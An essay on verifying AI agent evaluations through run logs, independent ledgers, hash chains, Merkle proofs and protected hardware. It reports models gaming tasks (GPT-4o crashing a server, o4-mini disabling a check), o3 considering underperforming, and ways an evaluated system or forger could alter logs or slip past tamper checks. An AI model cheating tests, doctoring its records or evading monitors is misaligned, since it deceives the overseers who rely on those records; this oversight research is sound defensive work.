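Many benchmarks for AI agents report only how many tasks an agent passed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such scores are not credible unless someone has analysed the logs. An agent may score high because it took a shortcut, or low because a tool was broken. Two agents with the same score may also have failed in different ways, one because of a syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the code.

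They tested this on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and has to follow a policy document. They used models to search the logs of 13 AI models for tasks with faulty grading, then checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors. Nine contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The benchmark's main measure estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average on this measure from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents had averaged less than 2% on the faulty ones. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

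The logs also showed that, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also address the objection that only outcomes matter, since an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. They reply that an evaluation is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a leaked answer predicts very little.

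The most serious objection is that people can't read all the logs either, so evaluators need models to read them and a way to check those models. Kirgis and colleagues think that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and they want evaluators to test the reader model against human labels. A risk-limiting audit would go further by limiting the chance that the reader model's mistakes have led to a wrong conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues also warn evaluators not to use a harness that leaves out significant parts of a run, but none of their four principles for log analysis concerns who writes the log.

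CAISI found cheating by systematically searching its old transcripts, and it published the results in December 2025. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. It found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in at least 4.8% of those from its internal version of CVE-Bench, in which agents have to exploit a known software vulnerability. In one case, GPT-4o flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding, instead of exploiting the vulnerability. In another, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check instead. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, but the models that reviewed the transcripts may have missed others, so the rates are lower bounds.

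CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this rare. A random sample of 74 logs would have about a 97% chance of including at least one cheating run at the CVE-Bench rate, but only a 20% chance at the Cybench rate. Missing the cheating matters little for most claims about an overall score, but it matters a great deal for a claim that the system never cheats.

Published logs also let other people recheck a score after a new problem is discovered. When users of SWE-bench found that agents could look up future fixes in a project's version history, they could search the logs of earlier submissions to assess the effect on scores. In the terms Appel and colleagues use for elections, the logs made those scores more contestable. Evaluators often have reasons to keep logs private, such as trade secrets or the risk that future models will train on the answers. CAISI suggests publishing a representative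 subset. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access, though the public then has to trust those evaluators' account of what the logs contain.

Tools for searching evaluation transcripts are improving. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute on how to build and validate such tools.

### Doing without a voter

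Nobody involved in an AI evaluation is well placed to confirm a run record the way a voter confirms a ballot. The evaluated system took the actions, but relying on it to verify the record would be like relying on a ballot-marking device to verify its own printout. The developers have a stake in the result. The experts weren't present for the run, so they know only what the record contains.

AI evaluators have a large advantage over election officials because they don't have to keep an AI system's actions secret. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard et al.) explains that voters must be unable to prove how they voted, because otherwise others could bribe or coerce them. As a result, nobody can settle a dispute about whether a ballot was misprinted. In an AI evaluation, a process outside the harness can record many of the system's commands, file changes and network requests as they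 happen. If the harness's log omits a download that a separate network log contains, evaluators have evidence that they can show to anyone.

Evaluators could also borrow the live audit by replacing the evaluated system with a simple script whose every action they know, then checking that the harness logs each action. This would catch ordinary faults in the harness, but not those that appear only when a capable system interferes with the logging.

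Somebody still has to make these comparisons. According to Bernhard and colleagues, a verifiable election becomes a verified one only if enough people are diligent, the checks are extensive and unpredictable, and the authorities act when a check fails. Software can compare two logs of every run, so diligence is less of a problem for AI evaluators than for election officials. But that software needs to be trustworthy too. Jamroga and colleagues accept audit software if its inputs and purpose are public, because anyone who doubts it can then write their own version. That argument works for a program that compares two logs, as long as the doubters can get the logs.

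Two matching logs establish only what both recorders could detect. They can show that a system opened a file containing the answers, but not whether it used the answers.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict or take an action, and the run record usually includes that reasoning. Even if the record copies it accurately, the reasoning may not describe what produced the verdict. A judge model might accept a piece of work because it is long and sounds confident, then write a tidy justification that mentions neither its length nor its tone.

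An audit can avoid this problem for most sub-judgments by having experts reach their own verdict from the question and the evidence. They should do so before they read the judge's reasoning, since a persuasive but irrelevant justification could lead them to repeat the judge's mistake.

This doesn't help when the sub-judgment is about the reasoning itself. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read the reasoning because some dangers never show up in the outcome. They cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities and then answered honestly. Its answer alone would look the same as one from a model that had never considered underperforming. An expert can confirm that o3 wrote that reasoning, but no record of the run can confirm that the reasoning describes why it answered as it did.

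Appel and colleagues faced the same limit with voters and settled for the vote as expressed. An evaluator can likewise limit claims about reasoning to what the system wrote. Experts can check the claim "The system wrote about deceiving its evaluators in 12 of 10,000 runs" against the records. They can't check the claim "The system considered deceiving its evaluators in only 12 runs", because it might have done so in other runs without writing it down.

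## Records written by the tested system's own software, and records written by a second party

Dai and colleagues call a run record hearsay if its only support comes from the harness, after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove that conduct. In their study of that name, they examined what agent software records about itself, tested whether readers notice false entries, and measured how much a second account of the run helps.

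### What agent software records about itself

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of them keeps one. Three keep only a log that the framework itself writes, and the other thirteen keep nothing of the kind. Fourteen either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite or delete parts of the record in normal use.

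Claude Sonnet 5 did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no adequate record. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings and agreed with 26 of 33, just below the researchers' 80% minimum, so the researchers base no claims on those findings. No person rechecked the finding about records, but anyone could refute it with one counterexample from public code. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly found that protection against later changes is the least developed feature of agent records.

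The easiest protection to add is a seal that the harness computes over its own record, such as a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before so that later changes are detectable. Dai and colleagues tested whether a seal exposes false records written by the harness itself. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider and modified the harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, saying that all the tests now passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

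Newer schemes can have the same gap. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that makes later changes to an agent's records detectable, but the system takes those records from hooks in the harness and can check only what the hooks expose. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes signed session logs but acknowledges that a valid signature does not show that the log covers every session or that its entries are true.

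Harnesses also leave things out of their records when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, the records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, nearly all because of these rejections. The rejected calls never ran, so they may not matter to an evaluator checking only whether the system completed its task, but they matter a great deal to one checking whether it tried something forbidden. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

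### How well readers detect false records

Dai and colleagues tested readers on 140 records, which they produced by running five harnesses twice on each of fourteen software-repair tasks, for at most seven minutes a run. Eight of the tasks recreate failures from real production systems, and six come from SWE-bench Verified. Three models from different companies read the records, along with the output of the failing test before each run and the changes to the code after it. They had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was addressing, and say whether anyone had altered the record. Volunteers did parts of the same work.

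For the question about alterations, a script copied 115 records and made one alteration to each copy. It removed an entry (an omission), changed one, for example from a failed test to a passed one (a rewrite), or added one for something that never happened (a fabrication). The researchers improved the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. The readers saw one version at a time.

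| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies (of 115) | Flagged unaltered records (of 115) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 56 (49%) | 6 (5%) | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 98 (85%) | 48 (42%) | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 56 (49%) | 23 (20%) | 33 |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | 42 (37%) | 11 (10%) | 31 |

Gemini flagged the most altered copies, but it also raised more false alarms than Sonnet. Both models flagged 50 more altered copies than unaltered records, so by this measure Gemini was no better at telling the two apart. A detection rate on its own can be meaningless. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a support agent and showed a judge model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them.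 It still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, and it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs just as often.

Naming the fault was a poor sign that a reader could vouch for the record, since Sonnet named it in 64% of runs without the record, using only the test output and code changes. The models also overrated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label what they rested on. Sonnet labelled 87% of its quotations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check confirmed this for only 69%. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Most of the confirmed passages were tool output that the harness itself had recorded, so they still depended on the harness.

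Readers do worst at detecting omissions. Dai and colleagues took the 14 aider records with a missing reply and asked two of the models directly whether each record was faithful. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 unfaithful, but also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. The models did much better with the invented sentence about passing tests, which Sonnet caught in all 14 records, probably because the records showed no such test run. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the same sentence as the agent's own report in all 14. Experts in a sample audit are closer to this second situation, because they judge the work and not the record.

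### Keeping an independent ledger

A harness can write anything in its own record, but to get any work done it has to call the model and act on its environment. Dai and colleagues placed their ledger at those two points and compared it with the record afterwards:

1. A proxy program passes messages between the harness and the model, and saves every request and reply.
2. A monitor logs every process that starts in the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, and every file that changes.
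3. Both programs write to a database that accepts new rows from them but no edits or deletions. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. After the run, another program splits the harness's record into entries, each of which is a passage of the agent's text, the content of a tool call, or a tool's output.
5. An omission check looks for the ledger's entries in the record and reports any that the record lacks.
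6. A fabrication check looks for the record's entries in the ledger and reports any that the ledger lacks. It also catches rewrites, because the changed text has no match.

Neither check relies on judging whether an entry looks plausible. The fabrication check needs a short list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds by itself. These exemptions are based on an entry's position in the record, not its wording, because a forger could copy an exempt phrase. The system takes about 230 lines of code, excluding the rules for each record format, and the proxy adds about a millisecond to each call.

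The table shows how the two checks did when they read one record at a time, as an auditor would.

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the fabrication check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs with false entries written during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
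| Runs with GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The fabrication check falsely flags 37 of the 115 unaltered held-out runs when it uses only the exemptions the researchers named before reading the records. When it also uses the exemptions they added later, it flags 1. Most of the 37 false alarms occur because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted this case for one harness and later extended the exemption to two more. The lower figure describes the finished rules, but the researchers fitted those rules partly to the records they were testing, so the higher figure is a better guide to what happens when auditors first apply the check to an unfamiliar record format.

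The runs with GPT-5.5 settle most of this doubt, because the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before any of those records existed. The check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. It flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a run on a different task, so it wasn't simply too lax to flag anything. The omission check reported missing entries in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. The 52 in the last row of the table includes five omissions that the original script missed because it misread one harness's database format.

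There were no false alarms in 140 records, but the true rate could still be about 2%, which would mean about 200 false alarms in an evaluation with 10,000 records. But unlike a reader's suspicion, each alarm identifies a specific entry that someone can look up in the ledger.

In the evaluation with 10,000 sub-judgments, hiding 400 of the 401 wrong acceptances meant that the experts needed 29,956 error-free draws for a 5% risk limit. The two checks missed 2 of 66 alterations, or 3%. At that rate, about 12 of the 400 would stay hidden. If the evaluators restored the true text of the others from the ledger, the experts would need 76 error-free draws, almost the same as with perfect records.

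This assumes that the forger makes the same kinds of change as the researchers' script. A forger who knows the rules would look for gaps, so Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's entries, and had it add one fabrication to each of 100 records. In 65 cases it wrote new text, and the check caught every one. In the other 35 it reused a genuine entry from the same run, and all 35 passed, because the check tested only whether the text was in the ledger. A forger could therefore take an agent's true report that a test had passed and repeat it at a point where the test had failed. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter version that matches each ledger entry to only one entry in the record, with an exception for repeated tool output. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from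 one harness.

### What the ledger cannot see

A harness could also give the model false information. The false text passes through the proxy, so the ledger and the record match. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failing test's output to a pass before the model saw it. In the 11 runs that had a failing result to change, the proxy's log contained the false pass. The monitor on the environment had also logged the exit code, a number returned by a program when it finishes, which shows whether the test failed. Comparing exit codes exposed the deception in all 11 runs and raised no alarm in 14 honest ones.

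In 2 of the runs with this harness, the code was still broken at the end. Sonnet correctly reported this when it had only the record, but when it also had the ledger, it reported that the fault was fixed. A second account can mislead a reader who trusts it if the false information entered before the point where the ledger starts.

If a harness alters the last output of a run, which never returns to the model, the ledger can show only the exit code, which indicates whether the program succeeded. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was of this kind. If the output came from a web search or a database query, a successful exit code wouldn't reveal that the harness had changed the text. The fabrication check also ignores the prompts that a harness writes, because nobody else witnesses them.

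The tasks were also short. Evaluators now test agents, sometimes in teams, on work that takes hours, and nobody has shown that the exemption rules work on such records. The study also treated the harness as the adversary. The researchers confined each GPT-5.5 run so that the proxy was its only connection to the outside, and no run made any other connection. But the agents were repairing code and had no reason to attack the ledger, so the study did not test the harder case of a capable system that wanted to hide its actions.

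### A second account of a judge's verdict

A sub-judgment made by a model also crosses a boundary, because a program sends the judge text and the judge returns a verdict. A proxy on the judge's connection can record both. If the judge runs code or opens files, a monitor can log that too. In an evaluation built as a tree, one judge's reply becomes part of the next judge's input, so auditors can use the same ledger to confirm that nobody changed a verdict on its way up. Experts who check the sample still have to decide whether the verdict is right.

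An accurate copy of the judge's input is still not enough. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) discovered this in an evaluation with 30 agent runs, reported in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* Their software converted each run record into a text for the judge but left out every tool call, because the harness stored those in a separate field. Of the 60 steps the judges had to assess, 53 looked blank. The texts still matched their hashes, since the software had computed the hashes after leaving out the calls. A proxy would have correctly confirmed that the judge received exactly those texts.

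The judges' answers didn't reveal the problem either. Claude Opus 5 often declined to decide when a step was blank. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 of 27 blank steps as errors, although the agent had acted correctly in all 27. The missing calls also distorted the study's result. With the incomplete texts, seeing the rest of a run appeared to make Opus 5 much better at identifying errors. Given that context, Opus 5 added 15 error flags on the 30 wrong steps and only 2 on the 30 correct ones. Once Xia and colleagues restored the calls, it added 2 on the wrong steps and none on the correct ones.

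The judge's input therefore needs to be compared with both an independent ledger of the run and a log of what the judge received. That log has to capture the input at the moment the judge reads it. In one of Xia and colleagues' tests, someone changed a text after the last check, and a program standing in for the judge read the changed version.

A second judge model would not count as a second writer, because it would read the same incomplete text and produce a new verdict on the run, not evidence of what the first judge received or returned. A model related to the one it checks is also not an independent checker. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grades for auditor independence and assigns zero to a model that audits invoices drafted by its own model family.

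If the judge is an open model, outsiders can test a recorded verdict by running the model again on the recorded input. The result may differ slightly even when everyone is honest. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with settings meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different outputs. Its method therefore runs the recorded output through a trusted copy of the model and measures how well the two agree. Within 300 tokens, or word fragments, this almost perfectly distinguished the stated model from a compressed version of it. An auditor could use this method to test whether a verdict came from the judge the evaluators named, but if the model is closed, only the provider can run the test.

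### Two accounts from one company

An independent ledger exposes a harness's false records only if the sandbox operator is honest. An operator with full control of the database could rewrite the ledger to match those records. The model's provider stores its own copy of each call, which the operator doesn't hold, so Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the two checks gave the same findings on the copies as on the ledger.

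This third record has gaps. For the two harnesses that the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The record also doesn't cover the processes and files in the sandbox, so it could not have exposed the harness that changed test results before the model saw them.

It also matters who retrieves the copies. An auditor of an AI evaluation should choose the calls and get the copies directly from the provider, much as financial auditors often ask a company's bank or customers to confirm its figures. Under PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the financial auditor has to choose the items, send the requests and receive the answers directly, and may not use an intermediary whose safeguards the company could override. If the company passes on outside information itself, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence says the auditor should test whether the company has changed it, or test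 the company's controls over it. Signed copies would make direct retrieval less important, because an auditor could accept a copy from the developers and check the signature. *VCT* (2026) notes that existing platforms give no reliable way to verify what a model generated, and *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers attach a signature to each response.

All this helps less when a developer tests its own model on its own servers, because it may then control the harness, the ledger and the provider's copies. In *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can defeat a dishonest recorder within one trust domain, meaning the systems that one party controls. They argue that investigators can only expose such a recorder by finding inconsistencies with records from other domains. In their design, a protected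 record from one witness is enough to describe what the log contains, but naming the party responsible for some harm also requires evidence about causes and independent witnesses in different domains.

Two records kept inside one company still offer protection if different people control them with different credentials. Comparing them can reveal a bug in the harness, as the SWE-agent records show, or an evaluated system that has altered one log but not the other. They give an outsider little protection against the company itself, or against an administrator who can change both.

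Separate control doesn't prevent shared mistakes. Xia and colleagues had two programs that checked the judge's inputs and the records behind them. The second program's author had not read the code containing the first, but both programs were based on the same written plan, which required every tool call to have a result and every result to have a call. Both programs checked only that each call had a result, so when the researchers planted a result that no call had produced, both accepted it. This was the only one of 34 planted faults that both missed, so the second program was still useful, but agreement between them was weaker evidence than it appeared.

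A developer that doesn't want to give outsiders access to its systems could run the evaluation inside secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which an auditor and a model's provider load the test and the model into a protected part of a processor. The hardware isolates the run and produces cryptographic evidence of it, which goes into a public registry with the results. An outsider then has to trust the hardware and the test code, but not the operator's account of what ran. However, if the test code leaves tool calls out of its record, they will still be missing when it runs inside secure hardware.

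## Detecting changes made after a record is written

Even if a run record is accurate when the software writes it, it may change later. A developer may alter it to get a better result, an evaluated system may gain access to the log files and edit them, or a storage fault may corrupt them.

Inventors faced a similar problem when they had to prove how early they had an idea. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the usual solution, a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. The inventor fills it in order, leaves no page blank and has a notary stamp it regularly. This works because paper shows signs of tampering and an outsider has seen the notebook. A digital file can change without leaving a mark on the disk, so the paper proposes protecting the data itself with cryptographic hashes.

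### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Its output for the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a file's hash quickly, but finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible. An auditor who has kept only the hash of a record can therefore detect any later change by hashing the record again and comparing the two hashes, though a mismatch doesn't show what changed.

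A run record grows entry by entry, so software usually protects it with a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

Here *X*ᵢ is the new entry, ‖ means "joined to", and *C*ᵢ is the hash of everything so far.

A toy version shows the effect. Let a number stand for each entry, and replace the hash function with a simple rule: multiply the previous result by 3, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Suppose the entries are 12 (the system opened a file), 45 (it ran a test) and 30 (it reported that the test failed). Starting from 0, the results are:

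- 3 × 0 + 12 = 12
- 3 × 12 + 45 = 81
- 3 × 81 + 30 = 273, which becomes 73

If a forger changes the 45 to 46, the last result becomes 76, and anyone who kept the 73 will notice. With this toy rule, the forger could hide the change by also changing the 30 to 27, which brings the result back to 73. A real hash function makes it infeasible to find such a compensating change.

Hash chains add very little time to AI-assisted work. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) measured a small software library that chains records of the steps in such work. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds with the chain and 0.24 microseconds without it. The 93-fold increase is still negligible beside a call to a model, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Verifying 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also ran 2,000 trials, 500 each of editing an event, swapping two, deleting one and inserting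 a false one, and verification detected the change every time. Since this follows from how hash chains work, the trials mainly tested the code.

### Cutting off the end or rebuilding the chain

A forger can defeat a simple chain by removing its last entries, because the remaining links still match. An evaluated system that cheated in the last ten minutes of a run could hide it just by deleting the entries from those minutes. Auditors have to know how long the chain was to detect the deletion. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) recommends storing earlier hashes elsewhere, along with the number of entries each one covers.

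In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) showed how to detect changes to a log kept on a machine that is only occasionally in contact with a trusted one. The two machines start with a shared secret key. The logging machine authenticates each entry with the current key, then replaces that key with its hash and destroys the old one. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who seizes the machine gets the current key but can't work out the earlier ones. When logging ends, the machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key. An attacker can still delete entries but can't forge a closing entry at an earlier point, so the trusted machine will detect that the log is incomplete.

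This scheme protects only what the logging machine wrote before the attack. If an evaluated system took over that machine 40 minutes into a run, evaluators could rely on the first 40 minutes of the log and nothing after that. Schneier and Kelsey argue that no security measure can do better, because from then on the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. They add that their scheme is unnecessary if the logging machine has a fast, secure and permanent connection to the trusted machine, because it can then send each entry there as soon as it is written. Evaluators who run tests in a data centre can often arrange such a connection.

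A forger who controls the whole stored chain can also change an entry and recompute every later hash, so that the new chain still verifies. Nakrani acknowledges that *AuditWeave* can't detect this on its own and would need to publish its latest hash somewhere outside the forger's control.

Haber and Stornetta designed a timestamping service that can reveal later changes to a document. A client sends the service the document's hash and receives a signed certificate with the time, a serial number and information from the previous client's certificate, so the certificates form a chain. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it into certificates that other people already hold. The only remaining attack is to fabricate a chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Printing a hash from the chain in a newspaper makes this much harder, because a forger can't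 change the copies that readers and libraries already have. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) shows its current hash printed in the *New York Times*.

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be much older. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that to prove a document was created after some moment, it has to report an event that nobody could have predicted. Evaluators could put a random number published that morning into the first entry of each run, so that a developer couldn't have written a clean record the week before. If the record is also timestamped, a forger would have to write it between the number's publication and the timestamp.

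More frequent timestamps shorten that time. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, group an AI agent's actions into batches and store one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each batch's hash also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. With 100 actions per batch, blockchain fees were $2.30 per 100,000 actions. The system added about 48 microseconds per action and detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, with no false alarms. They recommend a blockchain mainly for parties who haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust. A timestamping service that both the developer and the auditor accept may be cheaper.

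### Proving that one record belongs to the set

An auditor who draws a single record needs to know that the published hash covers it. With a hash chain, the auditor must also receive every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that a chain would require about 800 megabytes of hashes to prove that a log of 80 million events contains one randomly chosen event. Their own system needed about 3 kilobytes because it uses a Merkle tree.

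In a Merkle tree, software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Take four records with the hashes 12, 45, 30 and 71, and combine each pair with the toy rule, three times the left number plus the right one:

- The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 45 = 81.
- The second pair gives 3 × 30 + 71 = 161, which becomes 61.
- The root is 3 × 81 + 61 = 304, which becomes 4.

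Suppose an auditor knows that the root is 4 and receives the third record. The auditor hashes the record to get 30 and needs only two more numbers, 71 and 81. Combining 30 with 71 gives 61, and combining 81 with 61 gives 4, so the record belongs to the tree. If someone had changed the record so that its hash was 31, the result would have been 7 instead of 4.

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Fourteen levels can hold 2¹⁴ = 16,384 records, so an auditor can check any of 10,000 records with at most 14 hashes. In the tree that *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies, 8,192 of the 10,000 records need 14 hashes and the rest need 12 or fewer. At 32 bytes per hash, the proofs for all 74 draws in the earlier example take up about 33 kilobytes.

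The proofs reveal nothing readable about the other records, which helps developers who want to keep most of them private. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each action with its own key, so an operator can disclose three actions out of a thousand without exposing the others. But publishing a root doesn't force anyone to hand over a record or a key, so the developer and the auditor have to agree separately on who stores the records and who may read them.

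### Showing different versions to different people

In *RFC 9162*, Laurie and colleagues describe Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. A developer could likewise give an auditor one set of records and a regulator another, each with a valid root.

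People who hold an old root can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that a newer root covers the same records followed by any new ones. Suppose three records with the hashes 20, 55 and 38 join the four in the toy tree. The first two combine to 3 × 20 + 55 = 115, which becomes 15, and combining that with the third gives 3 × 15 + 38 = 83. The new root is 3 × 4 + 83 = 95. Anyone who kept the old root, 4, needs only the 83 to confirm that the new root builds on it. For a log with 10,000 records, a consistency proof needs at most 15 hashes.

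The proof is useful only if somebody asks for it. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will check a particular root. Even careful checking may fail if the auditor and the regulator never compare the roots they receive, since each may see a different history that is internally consistent. Crosby and Wallach therefore want either the log's users to pass the roots they receive to auditors, or the operator to publish every root where all auditors will see the same one.

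Newer logs use independent witnesses. A witness stores the last root it saw from a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. According to *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, users can protect themselves against split views by requiring signatures from enough witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and users require four signatures. Two conflicting versions would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If users required only two signatures, the developer could get both versions accepted by showing each to a different pair of honest witnesses.

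Evaluators who run many sandboxes at once can get some of this protection without relying on outsiders. They can use what Schneier and Kelsey call a hash lattice, in which machines regularly write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. A forger who rewrites one log then has to rewrite the others too. This scheme helps little if the same administrator controls all the machines.

Witnesses don't verify a log's contents. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness couldn't tell whether the firmware was legitimate. Witnesses to an AI evaluation's log would likewise sign its root even if all 10,000 records in it were false.

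### Linking each judgment to the ones below it

In an evaluation built as a tree, an expert also needs to know that the lower verdicts they check are the ones the higher judgment used. Suppose a model scores a branch from 1,000 verdicts, and someone later reruns the judge on 50 of them. Both versions of those 50 verdicts may have valid hashes and timestamps. An expert who receives the later version would be checking verdicts that had no effect on the result.

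To prevent this, the record of each higher judgment should contain the hashes of the exact lower records it used. For a branch of 1,000 verdicts, one Merkle root is enough. In the earlier example with ten branches, an expert who draws a verdict can then trace it to the overall result:

1. Hash the verdict's record and combine it with at most ten other hashes to get the branch's root.
2. Check that the record of the branch score contains that root.
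3. Hash the record of the branch score and check that the record of the overall result contains that hash.
4. Hash the record of the overall result and compare it with the published value.

If all four steps succeed, the verdict the expert checked is the one the branch score cites. The links also show the order in which the records were written, because nobody can include the hash of a record that doesn't exist yet. However, honest corrections take more work, because changing one verdict means issuing a new branch score and a new overall result. Evaluators should keep the old versions so that anyone can see what changed.

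Existing systems contain parts of this. *AuditWeave* stores each conclusion with a list of the model outputs, data transformations and documents it depends on, and the hash chain protects those lists. Tracing a conclusion back through 100,000 events took about a tenth of a second. When one agent delegates work to another, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system stores the hash of the request in the second agent's record.

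*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a signed bundle for each grant application that a model assesses. The bundle contains hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text that the model read, and it identifies the model, the scoring rubric and the output. Both input hashes would have helped Xia and colleagues, whose software hashed the judge's input only after dropping the tool calls. An expert with both versions of the input could repeat the conversion and notice that the calls were missing.

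The links show only which records the software attached to a judgment, so evaluators still need the log of what the judge received.

### Running the evaluation inside protected hardware

Hashing protects a record only from the moment that software computes the hash. Running the whole test in protected hardware, as *Attestable Audits* proposes, prevents the operator of the server from interfering before then. The prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines whose memory the rest of the server can't read. It works as follows:

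1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key.
2. The hardware signs a hash of the image together with the key.
3. The model's provider and the auditor check the signature, then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can read them. Neither sees the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The hardware signs the result together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the enclave publishes all of this.

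The final signature proves that genuine hardware from that vendor ran a particular software image, and that the image reported this result for this model and this test. It doesn't prove that the test was good. Bicakci makes the same point about grants. A signature of this kind can show that the right model applied the right rubric to an unmodified application, but not that the model made a good decision.

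The prototype publishes only one overall result, so an auditor has nothing to sample. A simple fix would be for the test code to compute a Merkle root of the individual run records and include it in the result, so that the hardware signs the root as well.

The prototype's overhead figures come from running a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy figures are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

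| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| 4 CPU cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| 8 CPU cores, no enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
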